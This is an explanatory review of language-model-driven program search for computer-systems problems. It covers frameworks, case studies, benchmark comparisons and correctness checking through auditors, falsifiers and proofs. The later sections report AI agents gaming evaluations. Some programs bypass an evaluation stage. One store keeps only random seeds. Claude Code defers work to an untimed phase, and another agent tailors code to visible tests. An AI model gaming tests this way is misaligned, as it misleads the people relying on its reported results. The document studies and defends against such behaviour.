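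The search started from a greedy program published by the AI company DeepSeek. It sorts experts from busiest to least busy, then gives each one to the least loaded GPU that still has room. This balances the load reasonably well, but the program assigns experts one at a time in a slow Python loop.

The evolved program deals the experts out in a zigzag, much as some fantasy-sports leagues let teams pick players. It goes through the GPUs in order, then in reverse order, and so on. For eight experts with loads from 8 down to 1 on four GPUs, the results are:

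| GPU | Same order each time | Zigzag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 3 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

Dealing in the same order each time gives GPU 0 twice the load of GPU 3, for a balance of 9/12, or 0.75, while dealing in a zigzag gives a balance of 1.

Greedy packing also scores 1 here. After the first four experts, GPU 3 has the lightest load, so it gets the expert with load 4. GPU 2 then gets the expert with load 3, and the final arrangement matches the zigzag's. With very uneven loads, greedy packing can do better than the zigzag. For loads of 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 on two GPUs with three places each, the zigzag gives totals of 13 and 8, while greedy packing gives 12 and 9.

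The advantage of the zigzag is speed. A greedy program has to know where the earlier experts went before it can place the next one. The zigzag needs only an expert's position in the sorted list, counting from zero:

```
block  = position // number_of_gpus     (whole-number division)
offset = position %  number_of_gpus     (remainder)
gpu    = offset                         if block is even
         number_of_gpus - 1 - offset    if block is odd
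```

The fifth expert has position 4, so with four GPUs its block is 1, its offset is 0 and it goes to GPU 3. No expert's place depends on another's, so a few operations on whole arrays can place them all at once.

The Berkeley group also had an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory, which already used a zigzag. The two versions of the group's paper report these average running times:

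| Program | October 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy starting program | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Unpublished laboratory version | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Best evolved program | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |

All of them had about the same balance, 0.66, which means that the busiest GPU had roughly one and a half times the average load. The October program was 146 times faster than the starting program, but much of that came from getting rid of a slow Python loop. The laboratory version is the more demanding baseline, and the October program was about five times faster than that. (A summary table in *Barbarians at the Gate* lists the speedup as only twofold.)

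The December program was 13 times faster than the laboratory version. Cheng and colleagues are inconsistent about which framework found it. The case study credits ShinkaEvolve, while the introduction and the group's SIGOPS post credit OpenEvolve. Both accounts also say that GEPA's seat-allotment method contributed to the speedup. The case study is the most specific, and the program it prints is a zigzag.

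A 13-fold speedup was probably not typical. Over three runs on this problem, ShinkaEvolve averaged a combined score of 0.118 with GPT-5 and 0.120 with Gemini 3, both below the 0.127 listed for the best human-designed program. GEPA with GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.134.

The October search, which used OpenEvolve, first replaced the Python loops with array operations and later found the zigzag. At first the zigzag helped little and sometimes made the balance worse. The large gain came when later candidates used it in several parts of the program instead of only the first. A selector based only on the current best score could easily lose such an idea.

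The search made much less progress on which experts to copy. Candidates copied the least-used experts, made too many copies of the popular ones, or divided the copies in proportion to demand. Few of these attempts raised the score, and the search settled on the obvious rule of copying only overloaded experts. Many of the 300 rounds therefore brought no improvement. Still, the laboratory's program was not public, so the models are unlikely to have copied its zigzag from their training data.

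### Glia

The model can learn from a score how well a program did, but not why. *Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to find out why. A Researcher agent reads the simulator's code, runs experiments and writes scripts to analyse the results. A Supervisor agent sees only the task and the Researcher's output, and asks questions when the work stalls.

The main test was to route requests among four GPUs running copies of a language model. Under the usual method, which sends each request to the GPU with the shortest queue, requests took about 40 seconds on average. The Researcher tried about ten simple variations without success, then measured where the time was going. It found that 26% of requests restarted partway through, and that these took about 11 seconds longer than the rest.

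The restarts happened because a request needs more GPU memory as its answer grows. When memory runs out, the serving software evicts the newest request and throws away its progress. The Researcher tried to prevent this by spreading memory use more evenly, but the best version was only 3% faster than the usual method.

The Supervisor then asked why the restarts persisted. The Researcher worked out that even with perfectly balanced load, a GPU would run out of memory if it was nearly full to begin with. The router cannot predict how many tokens a request will generate, and a request with a 50-token prompt might generate 1,500. The solution was to leave some memory free on each GPU and make new requests wait when there was too little.

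The first version nearly eliminated restarts but raised the average time to more than 50 seconds, because it held requests back for too long. A search guided only by the score might have dropped the idea here. The Researcher adjusted two settings and brought the average down to just over 30 seconds. The Supervisor then suggested combining this with an earlier experiment that served short prompts first, and the average fell below 23 seconds.

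The process took 20 simulations and less than two hours. A systems researcher with over 20 years of experience needed more than 100 simulations and two weeks to reach similar conclusions. On four real GPUs, the policy reduced slowdown (response time relative to an idle system) by a factor of more than 4.5 compared with the usual method.

Hamadanian and colleagues compared Glia with OpenEvolve and two older search methods, FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics. With 15 simulations each, Glia's policies were 1.3 to 1.4 times faster than those from the other methods. With 100 simulations, a single Glia run did no better than before, because it had usually finished or filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The other methods kept improving, and FunSearch roughly caught up. Taking the best of several Glia runs put Glia ahead again, with policies 1.3 times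 faster than FunSearch's and 1.6 times faster than OpenEvolve's.

Glia therefore led at both budgets. However, its designers ran all the direct comparisons, which covered only one routing problem and one 2025 model, OpenAI's o3.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an agent has to predict why a change should help before testing it. The agent achieved a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls, whereas FunSearch generated two million programs for a single mathematical construction. The comparison is loose because FunSearch used much weaker models.

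### Letting an agent run the search

An ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor can also carry out the whole loop if a researcher asks it to write a program, test it and keep improving it. The agent then chooses what to look at and when to try something new. But in a long search, old attempts fill its context window, which makes each further step more expensive and can keep the agent working on a failing idea.

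*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around such an agent. The agent can test ideas freely before submitting a candidate for an official score. A separate server scores candidates so that the agent can't tamper with the evaluator. The server also stores every attempt in a database. When the agent gets stuck or its context becomes too expensive, it writes down what it has learned and stops. A new agent then starts with an empty context and access to the same database.

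The new agent can search the database in any way. One short query returns the best candidate for each idea, which is the MAP-Elites rule. In a test of eight sessions, three agents used that query.

The table shows scores on five of the Berkeley group's problems. Every system used Claude Opus 4.6 and submitted at most 100 candidates. EvoX is a framework that rewrites its own selection rule when progress stalls, and CORAL is another system built around coding agents.

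| Problem | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert balancing | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.149 | **0.153** |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.26 |
| Table reordering | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.731 | **0.737** |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,774 | 3,802 | 3,984 | 4,566 | **4,651** |
| Copying data between clouds (lower is better) | 627.2 | 627.8 | 623.5 | 618.4 | **618.0** |

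The two agent systems did best on every problem where the systems' scores differed, though AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL was small. AgentDiscover's agent can run many experiments of its own before each submission, so equal numbers of candidates don't mean equal effort. Each score also comes from a single run.

In a fairer test, every system had the same budget for Claude Opus 5 and had to speed up a program on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover got the program down to 1,016 cycles for $25. EvoX, the best of the other four systems, got it to 1,225 cycles for the same amount and was still at 1,098 after spending $118. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also repeated their runs on nine tasks, and AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine.

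Gupta and colleagues compared 30 fixed search strategies and found that none was reliably better than a simple baseline and that the full version of OpenEvolve came last. If no fixed strategy suits every problem, it makes sense to let a capable model choose one as it goes.

Other groups are still improving the fixed loop. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a framework that gives more of the budget to islands that have recently made progress. The framework matched or beat human designs on six of seven systems problems. *SeaEvo* (2026) adds a lasting, plain-language record of strategies to existing frameworks and improves their results in most settings.

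### How many runs a comparison needs

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rankings depend on luck and budget. They ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on three systems problems. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same small model. They then calculated the best score a researcher could expect from any number of runs between 1 and 40.

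On copying data between clouds, the order changed completely:

| Framework | One run | Best of 40 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaEvolve | **1.50** | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | **1.82** |

EvoX's typical run scored the lowest of the three (higher is better), but its occasional good runs scored higher than any run of the other two. AdaEvolve was therefore the better choice for a researcher who could afford only one run, and EvoX for one who could afford 40.

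The best way to divide a budget between runs varied just as much. With about 800 candidates for placing AI models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Some searches also stopped improving long before the end. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve reached its best score after 40 of its 200 rounds, but that score was worthless because the winning program skipped almost all the transactions.

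These results weaken most of the comparisons above, because Cheng and colleagues ran each framework only three times per model, and the table for AgentDiscover shows only one run of each system. A large and repeated lead, like AgentDiscover's on the simulated processor and in the nine repeated tasks, is much better evidence than a win by a few thousandths on one problem.

More runs can also show that a problem still needs work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a score of 26.26 as the known optimum for placing AI models, but Oved and colleagues report 26.79 from the best of 40 AdaEvolve runs. Either 26.26 isn't the optimum or the evaluator has a gap that the program exploited.

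### How searches fail

For *Barbarians at the Gate*, the researchers had a language model examine 420 records from their searches and sort the failures into three groups.

| Group | Approximate share | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime errors | One third | The program does not compile, does not fit the evaluator, or runs out of time or memory |
| Search failures | One half | The search settles on one design too early, keeps producing near-copies, or makes edits that contradict one another |
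| Algorithm failures | The rest | The program runs but ignores a requirement, makes only a shallow change, suits only the test workloads, or exploits the evaluator |

Some of the near-copies only renamed variables or added logging. In the study of copying data between clouds, one search kept switching between two methods without making progress on either. These searches used models from 2025. A current agent that tests its code before submitting it should produce far fewer of the simplest runtime errors.

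Failed programs can still contain good ideas. Cheng and colleagues had OpenEvolve repair some of them. Fixing a simple syntax error in a transaction scheduler led to a final score 1.1 times higher. A table-reordering program that had not finished after 600 seconds took 2.6 seconds once repaired, and it was the best program of that OpenEvolve run. The group therefore advises giving failed programs a low score instead of discarding them. ShinkaEvolve allows only correct programs to have descendants, so it would lose such ideas unless something repaired the programs first.

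More detailed feedback helped up to a point. On the spot scheduler, the group tried three levels:

| Feedback to the model | Cost reduction |
| --- | --- |
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst cases | 13.0% |
| Full details of every trace | 10.2% |

They think that the full details led the model to fit its policy too closely to particular traces.

The choice of models is another possible remedy. In October, the group recommended using two at once, a slower reasoning model to come up with new ideas and a faster one to refine them. The search for a spot scheduler, for example, used GPT-5 for 20% of its candidates and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the other 80%. The group found that using more than two models often made the search unstable because their ideas conflicted.

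This advice came from experience with a few problems, and the group did not publish a controlled experiment comparing the use of two models with the use of one or three. By December they were testing one model at a time and recommending short trial runs to choose a model. With GEPA, GPT-5 did better on problems that required combining several techniques, while Gemini 3 wrote shorter programs and did better on the spot scheduler.

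When a search stalls, advice based on its history can help it make progress again. For placing AI models, ShinkaEvolve detected that simple local changes had stopped working and suggested a binary search, which helped. For copying data between clouds, however, it recommended reusing the same network links to save money, which congested the links and slowed the transfers.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested advice more carefully on transaction scheduling. They copied partly finished searches at 15 points and continued each one with and without advice from a second, stronger model that had read the agent's reasoning. With the advice, the next agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of cases, and without it in 33%. After two more sessions, the search with advice was ahead in ten cases, level in two and behind in three. Some of the benefit may have come from the stronger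 model's ability.

Across the experiments, when a search had gone more than five candidates without improvement, an agent starting again with an empty context was more likely to find a better program than one that carried on. Running four agents in parallel found good programs sooner but did not reduce the cost of finding them.

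## What the cheap early results show

Students in the Berkeley group ran searches on eleven tasks in parallel during the summer of 2025, and the group published the results that October. According to the paper's summary, nine results beat their baseline, one matched it and one was worse. No search took more than 12 hours or cost more than $20. The upper limits for the eleven tasks add up to about 42 hours and $132.

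| Task | Baseline | Result | Time | Cost, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spot scheduling, one region | Published method | Saves 7% more on average, up to 16% | 5 h | $20 |
| Spot scheduling, several regions | The team's extension of that method | 26% cheaper | 1 h | $5 |
| Transaction scheduling, offline | Published method for a stricter problem | 20% better | Under 2 h | $20 |
| Table reordering | Published method | Similar reuse, 3.9 times faster | 1 h | $7 |
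| Expert balancing | Unpublished laboratory program | Same balance, twice as fast | 5 h | $10 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | Published method | 18.5% cheaper | 40 min | $5 |
| Copying data between clouds | Published method | Same cost | 1 h | $5 |
| Repairing network measurements | Published method | Repair score 9 points higher, confidence score 30 points higher | 8 h | $10 |
| Sparse attention | Published method | 7% better on error and density | 4 h | $15 |
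| Teams of AI agents | Published method | Completes 7 points more of the test tasks | Under 2 h | $15 |
| Compressing an AI model | In-house method | Similar size, perplexity 14.2% worse | 12 h | $20 |

Sparse attention reduces computation by comparing each word with only some of the others. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so higher is worse.

### What the prices leave out

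The times and costs cover only the automated search. Someone also had to write the prompts, adapt the evaluators and set up the experiments, which typically took between a few hours and a few days. The group did not report this effort task by task because it was hard to measure consistently. When the search took an hour, the preparation probably took longer.

The group says this human effort is still orders of magnitude less than developing a solution by hand, but that may overstate the difference. Three months contain about 60 working days, so three days of preparation would be a twentyfold reduction, and five hours nearly a hundredfold. A three-month project also often includes building the simulator, which the students already had for several tasks.

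The group also had expert knowledge. At least six of the eight published papers that supplied the baselines share an author with the October paper. This makes it less likely that the group chose weak baselines, since few people want to make their own method look bad. But a researcher who is new to a problem would probably need longer to write a good evaluator for it.

### Spot scheduling

When a job falls behind schedule, the published policy, Uniform Progress, takes any spot machine it can get. This can waste money if the provider soon takes the machine back. Suppose spot machines cost 30% of the on-demand price, set-up takes 12 minutes, and the provider takes the machine back after 15. The job gets three minutes of work for the price of 4.5 on-demand minutes, and then may have to start another set-up.

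The evolved policy records recent spot availability and classifies conditions as stable, moderate or unstable. It compares the time left before the deadline with the time the job still needs, plus a safety margin that grows after recent interruptions. If conditions are unstable and there is time to spare, it waits, even when a spot machine is available. When time runs short, it moves to an on-demand machine until it has rebuilt the margin.

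This policy emerged slowly. By round 90 it tracked recent availability, and by round 180 it also adjusted its safety margin. Selective waiting appeared only in the final version, in round 389 of 400, so a search with half as many rounds would have missed it.

The choice of framework and model also mattered. In a separate trial, GEPA's policy beat the simple greedy policy by only 4%. OpenEvolve's policy beat greedy by 23.8% and the published method, Uniform Progress, by 7%, so Uniform Progress is roughly 16% better than greedy and well ahead of GEPA's policy.

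The multi-region version had no published baseline, so the team extended Uniform Progress to create one. If the local region has no spot machine, this baseline tries the others in a fixed rotation, regardless of price. The evolved policy looks for cheaper regions while a job has time to spare, and prioritizes finishing once the deadline is close. Some of its 26% saving probably comes from using prices, which the baseline ignores. Always picking the cheapest region with an available machine would have been a harder baseline to beat.

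### Transaction scheduling

A database runs many transactions at once, but two that change the same record have to take turns, so the order in which transactions start affects how long the whole set takes. The published method, Shortest Makespan First, starts with a random transaction. It then repeatedly samples a few of the remaining ones and adds whichever lengthens the schedule least, which tends to keep conflicting transactions apart.

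The original problem is online. The scheduler can't revise its order later, doesn't know exactly what each transaction will read or write, and has to run in time proportional to the number of transactions. Under these rules, the search started from a random scheduler and ended up with Shortest Makespan First. (One passage in the October paper names the published method as the starting program, which would make this result meaningless, but another passage and the December paper both say that the search started from a random scheduler.)

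The group thinks the model had probably seen the published paper during training, which researchers call contamination. The result suggests that the framework can reproduce a good method, but gives little evidence about whether the framework could have invented one.

In the offline version, the scheduler has the whole batch in front of it and can rearrange it freely, as some databases allow. Here the search found a program that cut the total time by 34% compared with the published method. It works as follows:

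1. Sort the transactions so that those with the fewest writes come first, and shorter ones come first among equals.
2. Take out each transaction in turn, try it in every position and put it in the best one. Repeat until nothing improves.
3. Swap random pairs and keep the swaps that help.
4. Try a few random schedules in case one happens to be better.

These are mostly standard search techniques, and the looser rules make them usable. Each test trace had 500 transactions, so one pass of step 2 scores 500 × 500, or 250,000, complete schedules. As printed in the paper, the published method samples eight transactions at a time, so it needs at most 4,000 much smaller calculations.

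The 34% therefore reflects both a new algorithm and the extra time and information it was given. The group knew of no published solution to the offline problem, but an ordinary local search with the same time and information would have been a more informative baseline. Even so, the automated search let the researchers explore a changed version of their problem in under two hours, without redesigning the algorithm by hand.

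### Table reordering

In this task, a language model can reuse computation when consecutive rows of a table begin with the same text. The rows can go in any order, and so can the fields within each row, so a table with n rows and m fields has n! × (m!)ⁿ possible arrangements. Even a table with three rows and three fields has 1,296.

The published method therefore takes a shortcut. It gives each value in the table this score:

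score = length² × (number of appearances − 1)

A 20-character value that appears five times scores 400 × 4, or 1,600, while a five-character value that appears 40 times scores 25 × 39, or 975. The method groups the rows that contain the highest-scoring value, moves that value to the front, and repeats this on what remains. It is slow because it recounts the values each time.

The evolved program counts them once and stores the result. It splits large tables into pieces, then compares each row with the one before it and puts the matching fields first, starting with the longest. The share of reused text stayed about the same, but the reordering ran about three times faster.

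Some of that speedup comes from ordinary programming. The new version replaces slow lookups in Pandas, a Python data library, with direct operations. The value of the speedup also depends on how long the language model takes. If reordering took three seconds and the model calls that followed took an hour, the faster program would save two seconds out of about an hour.

### What each result had to beat

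Six of the nine wins were against a published method on the kind of problem it was designed for. These are the most persuasive results, though they vary a lot. For placing AI models on GPUs, the search added a useful final stage that keeps moving or swapping models as long as this reduces the load on the busiest GPU. For network measurements, the search raised the repair score from 86% to 95%, but the prompt included hints from the published paper.

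The win on expert balancing was over an unpublished program, which outsiders can't inspect. The other two wins were on problems with no established method to beat: offline transactions and spot scheduling across regions.

The search drew with the published method on copying data between clouds. Its solution sent one copy to a cheap intermediate region and forwarded it from there, which cost 31.1% less than sending a separate copy to every destination. The published method already did much the same thing.

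In the compression task, the search took 12 hours because each evaluation involved compressing and testing a whole AI model. The search only adjusted the numbers in a formula that people had written. The group itself describes the result as closer to automated tuning than to a new compression method.

The October paper's appendix also describes a twelfth task, making a caching algorithm run well on a GPU, which the summary table omits. After 120 rounds and about $20, the program was faster than the poor version it started from, but still slower than the researchers wanted, and it failed some tests of unusual cases. With this task included, the record is nine wins in twelve.

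### Figures that disagree

Several results have more than one value, depending on where in the papers a reader looks.

| Task | October summary table | October text | December paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert balancing | 2 times faster | 5 times | 5 or 13 times |
| Spot scheduling, several regions | 26% | 26% or 48% | 17% |
| Transaction scheduling, offline | 20% | 34% | 34% or 60% |
| Table reordering | 3.9 times faster | 3 times | 3 times |
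| Compressing an AI model | Perplexity 14.2% worse | Slightly better than the starting program | Not included |

Different runs or baselines may explain some of these gaps. For expert balancing, the running times published in October support the fivefold figure. For spot scheduling across regions, the detailed case study reports a figure of 26%, and the 48% figure appears only in an introductory list.

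The three offline transaction figures differ substantially. If they all refer to total running time, they imply 25%, 52% or 150% more transactions per second.

The most impressive numbers have also been repeated most widely. Demirbas repeated a claim of 30% to 50% lower costs than published baselines. But in the October table, the largest cost reduction against a published method is 18.5%, and the 48% figure comes from a task that had no published baseline.

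Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) advertise 35% cost savings in cloud scheduling in a short post. In the December paper, 35% is the largest saving over Uniform Progress on any single trace, and the average saving is 6%.

### The December follow-up

The December study dropped two of the eleven tasks, compression and sparse attention, and added congestion control. Its results therefore leave out the one clear loss in the October table. The group may have had a practical reason, since the December paper mentions compression as an example of a task that is too slow to evaluate.

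Cheng and colleagues report that most solutions took under eight hours and cost less than $30, but these figures cover a single search. The full procedure uses three frameworks, two models and three runs of each combination, so it takes 18 searches per task and could cost up to about $540. That is still cheap, but the headline results come from the best of those searches, so some of their lead may be due to luck.

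Scores could vary substantially between runs. On transaction scheduling, ShinkaEvolve with Gemini 3 averaged 3,932 with a standard deviation of 343, or about 9% of the mean. The October results were single scores with no standard deviation.

Single-region spot scheduling is the best-supported replicated result. GEPA with Gemini 3 found a policy that saved 6% more than Uniform Progress, close to the October policy's 7%. Both policies estimate how stable the spot machines are and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Two searches with different tools found similar policies, so the first result is less likely to have been a fluke.

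OpenEvolve, which produced the October policy, did not beat Uniform Progress on average in December, possibly because the December searches were shorter. They stopped after 100 rounds, and after 100 rounds in October the policy did little more than track recent availability.

On transactions, the search again matched the published method online and beat it offline. The reported saving on spot machines across several regions fell from 26% to 17% between the papers, although they describe the same baseline and number of traces.

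Some of the other case studies appear to reuse the October results. The December account of table reordering lists the same older models and the same milestones at rounds 32, 72 and 97. The headline figures for copying data, placing models, repairing measurements and organising agents are also unchanged. For these tasks, the new evidence is the average scores from the repeated runs.

In the new congestion-control result, the search may simply have fitted a rule to the test. The test has ten senders start transmitting to one receiver at the same moment, and the most useful change made each new sender start at a tenth of the maximum speed instead of full speed. Ten senders at that speed add up to exactly one full link, though the paper calls the change counterintuitive. With 100 senders, the same rule would start with ten times the traffic the link can carry, and a sender on an empty link would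 start needlessly slowly.

Farahbakhsh et al. and Oved et al. have since run new searches on several of these problems, and often reached similar or better scores. This confirms that language models can find high-scoring programs for the group's problems, but the scores don't measure how those programs would perform in a working service. The case studies report no deployments. The closest to practical use is the network-measurement task, where the AI's ideas helped the researchers design a better algorithm themselves.

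### Memory and borrowed ideas

Contamination is a more serious problem for the draws than for the wins. A model that matches a published method may have memorised it, which could explain the results on copying data and online transactions. A program that clearly beats the published method can't be just a copy of it, although its parts may still come from elsewhere.

The problem will get worse for anyone who reuses these tasks, because the October paper includes several of the evolved programs and later models may have trained on them. A new model that does well on expert balancing might be reproducing the 2025 solution from its training data.

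Borrowing can be valuable in itself, of course. In their SIGOPS post, Cheng and colleagues describe the use of ideas from other fields as one of the method's most exciting capabilities. The December paper lists five examples, but three of them owe a good deal to people:

- For congestion control, the paper credits the search with adapting the idea of power from physics. The starting program already calculated a power signal, and so did the published method it came from.
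- For network measurements, the search used the rule that what flows into a point must flow out again. The problem statement already involved checking whether the counters at the two ends of a link agree.
- For expert balancing, the seat-allotment method followed a researcher's hint.

The case for the other two is better. One program for offline transactions worked out which order of each pair would run faster, then combined these preferences much as a ranked voting system does. In spot scheduling across regions, a program tracked each region's success rate and gave priority to regions it had not tried, a standard approach in machine learning. Neither technique is new, but a specialist in databases or cloud computing might not have thought to use it.

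### The critics' reading

Demirbas reviewed the October paper after reading it live on video with Aleksey Charapko, another distributed-systems researcher. He objects to the lack of difficult correctness problems, and says that each search changes only one component and cannot handle interactions across a whole system. He also points out that the method depends on good simulators, but the field undervalues them and so has little shared infrastructure for automated testing.

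Cheng and colleagues do not mention him in the SIGOPS post, but they address some of the same points. They accept that changes across several components remain difficult, and call for agents that can work on a full codebase. In 2026 an agent designed a consensus protocol, which has weakened this objection, though the work required careful preparation by experts.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts about correctness. Cheng and colleagues say that performance work rarely changes what a system does, so a program can often check, for example, that a new load balancer still schedules every task. They see this as a reason to start with such problems, while Demirbas cautions against generalising from them for the same reason. He is right about the eleven tasks, which provide almost no evidence about problems where correctness is hard to check.

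He complains more broadly that language models offer "high-throughput mediocrity", meaning that they cover a lot of ground but mostly reproduce what people have already done. The rediscovered methods fit that description, but the spot-scheduling policy fits it less well because it fixes a real weakness in a prize-winning method. Most of the other wins fall in between, as competent improvements that an expert could probably have made with enough time.

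Demirbas thinks the tools can speed up prototyping when they are given small, well-defined pieces of work, and that faster prototyping may lead to better designs. But he expects checking the results to remain the bottleneck, because human attention does not scale. He considers the time when he supervised six or seven PhD students at once the worst of his career as an adviser, and he would rather work with two good students than receive 50 mediocre ones for free.

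Brooker is more hopeful. He thinks cheap optimisation could lead either to the best decade systems research has had or to a hundred times more papers with a tenth of the insight, depending partly on how conferences and funders respond. Demirbas quotes this forecast and thinks the second outcome is more likely.

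## Checking that the winning candidate is correct

Suppose a database holds a counter with the value 10, and two clients each add 1 to it. Each client has to read the current value and then write back a new one. If their steps overlap, this can happen:

| Step | Client A | Client B | Stored value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Writes 11 | | 11 |
| 4 | | Writes 11 | 11 |

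The counter should now be 12, but it is 11 because client B has overwritten client A's change, an error called a lost update. A throughput graph would show two completed operations in either case. A correct store might make B wait until A has finished, so the faulty store would probably show higher throughput.

Data races cause similar trouble. They occur when two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them changes it. A read may then return half of an old value and half of a new one, which is called a torn read, but it still appears in the graph as a completed read. A store can also violate durability, the guarantee that saved data will survive a crash. If it replies "saved" before the data reach the disk, it responds faster, and nobody notices the fault until a machine fails.

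Tests that check the stored values can find such faults only if the steps happen to run in a bad order. The four steps above have six possible orders, and four of them lose an update. If each client took ten steps instead of two, there would be 184,756 possible orders for two clients and about 5.6 trillion for three.

### Fast designs with hidden faults

Zheng and colleagues ran into both kinds of fault when they used Jitskit to build stores for their own hardware. They gave it $50 to produce a key-value store for a cluster whose machines can read and write one another's memory directly over the network. It produced the store mentioned earlier, a B+ tree (a common type of sorted index) that was fast but lost updates. The specification did not fully define what should hold across several operations.

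In another experiment, Jitskit designed a store for hardware that lets several machines share memory. The store was efficient and scaled well, but it contained a data race that the researchers found only by inspecting the code. Because of the race, the store was not linearizable. A linearizable store behaves as if each operation happened at a single instant between its start and its end.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how fast the two designs were or how many other runs they made, so the experiments can't show how common these faults are. The lost updates came from a loosely stated goal, while the data race was a bug that the tests missed. Jitskit's auditing agent evidently didn't stop either one.

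Candidates can also avoid part of the test. In one task from *Barbarians at the Gate*, language models wrote programs to detect failures in teams of AI agents. Some of these programs bypassed a stage of the evaluation and scored highly without doing the whole job.

### Tests and auditing agents

The Berkeley group proposes combining several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests designed to make a candidate fail. A wrong answer, such as a missed deadline in the spot-scheduling study, should disqualify a candidate outright.

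The test data also need to be hard to predict. Liu and colleagues describe a Jitskit run in which throughput jumped about sixfold after roughly 12 rounds without progress. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that the store no longer kept the values. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed, so the agent stored only the 16-byte seed and recomputed the value on every read. For 250 million values of 100 bytes each, that would reduce 25 GB to 4 GB. The returned bytes were all correct, so the store passed its tests. Liu and colleagues recommend values with hidden random content and tests that restart the store and check what it has kept.

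An agent that can see or influence the tests has more ways to cheat. When the researchers gave Claude Code the same kind of task without Jitskit's other agents, one of the stores it wrote postponed updating the index until the untimed checking phase. In *JetStream* (Balasingam, Ngom and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote fast code for particular database queries. A single Claude Code agent tailored its code to the query parameters in the visible tests, and the code failed on the hidden tests. JetStream's own pipeline has a separate program control the tests.

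Jitskit's auditing agent goes further by adding tests during the search. In a 50-round run on the Meta caching workload, the auditor ran every 15 rounds and accounted for about 1% of the $79 cost. One of its tests scrambled the keys, which ruled out the array-index shortcut described earlier. Replacing the shortcut with a real hash function reduced throughput by 17%.

That run also produced two data races. In one, a thread wrote into another thread's buffer, and the tests found torn reads at a rate of 0.06%. In the other, readers detected changes by checking a small word stored with each value, but overwriting a value with one of equal length left that word unchanged. A reader could therefore accept a half-written value, which happened about once in 225 million reads.

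If such failures are independent, a test with a million reads would have about a 0.4% chance of finding this race. The tests in this run made up to 1.07 billion checks, which would raise the chance to over 99%. Few researchers would run a test that long unless it was already part of the search.

Even with an auditor, some of the finished stores could lose data. One discarded a new value if it had to search more than 64 slots to place it, and its code included a comment that this "should be extremely rare". Another silently overwrote old keys once a buffer filled up, which did not happen during the 30-second benchmark. Liu and colleagues think preventing such faults will probably require verification or stronger checking.

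### Falsifiers and proofs

A falsifier searches systematically for an execution that breaks the specification. It can explore the possible orders of steps, or turn the question into a logical formula for a solver. For the counter, it could return the sequence in the table above, which an agent could use to fix the code. But the search covers only executions up to a chosen size, so a search limited to two clients can miss a fault that needs three.

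A machine-checked proof can cover every execution. Much of the recent work on generated systems uses Verus, a proof checker for Rust programs. The programmer states what must be true before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards, then adds notes explaining why the guarantee holds. Verus translates these into logical formulas and checks them with a solver. An agent can write the notes, and nobody has to trust them, because Verus rejects any that do not support the guarantee.

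*GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) illustrates this with a program that counts how many values in a table exceed a threshold. The proof shows that, throughout the loop, the program's count equals the number of qualifying values in the rows examined so far. This is true at the start, when both numbers are zero. Each step keeps it true because the program adds 1 exactly when the next value qualifies. When the loop ends, the program has examined every row, so the count must be correct for any table and threshold.

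For the shared counter, a proof would have to show that no other client changes the stored value between a client's read and its write. Without a lock or something equivalent, another client can change the value in that interval, so the proof fails.

### A performance loop and a proof loop

Zheng and colleagues propose a search that uses all of these defences. It has a loop for finding fast designs and another for proving them correct:

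1. A planning agent proposes a design, and a coding agent writes it in Rust and runs basic tests.
2. A "pre-critic" reads the code and rejects designs that look too slow to be worth measuring.
3. The evaluator benchmarks the remaining candidates. If one improves on earlier results, it enters the proof loop. Otherwise, a critic analyses the measurements for the planner.
4. In the proof loop, a falsifier looks for a violation. If it finds one, the example goes back to the planner.
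5. If it finds none, other agents write a proof and Verus checks it. When a proof fails, the agents can revise it without changing the program. If the program uses a Rust feature that Verus doesn't support, the planner looks for a similarly fast design without it.
6. The search ends when a verified candidate meets the performance target.

The proof comes late because it is expensive, and the falsifier comes before it because trying to prove a faulty program correct wastes effort.

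Jitskit and Verus already exist, and Zheng and colleagues have tried writing proofs for generated code. The combined pipeline, including the pre-critic and a library of reusable specifications, is still a proposal, so there are no results for the whole system. Benchmarking one candidate took about four hours in preliminary studies. The agent that wrote the proofs used substantially more tokens than the one that wrote the code, but the paper gives no figure.

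The hardest part of such a proof is connecting low-level code to a simple description of what it should do. Zheng and colleagues call this "not that difficult" for models like GPT-6 Astra, but costly. Human-written proofs were already long. The paper cites CertiKOS, a 2016 operating-system kernel with 13 times as much proof as program.

### Systems that agents have already verified

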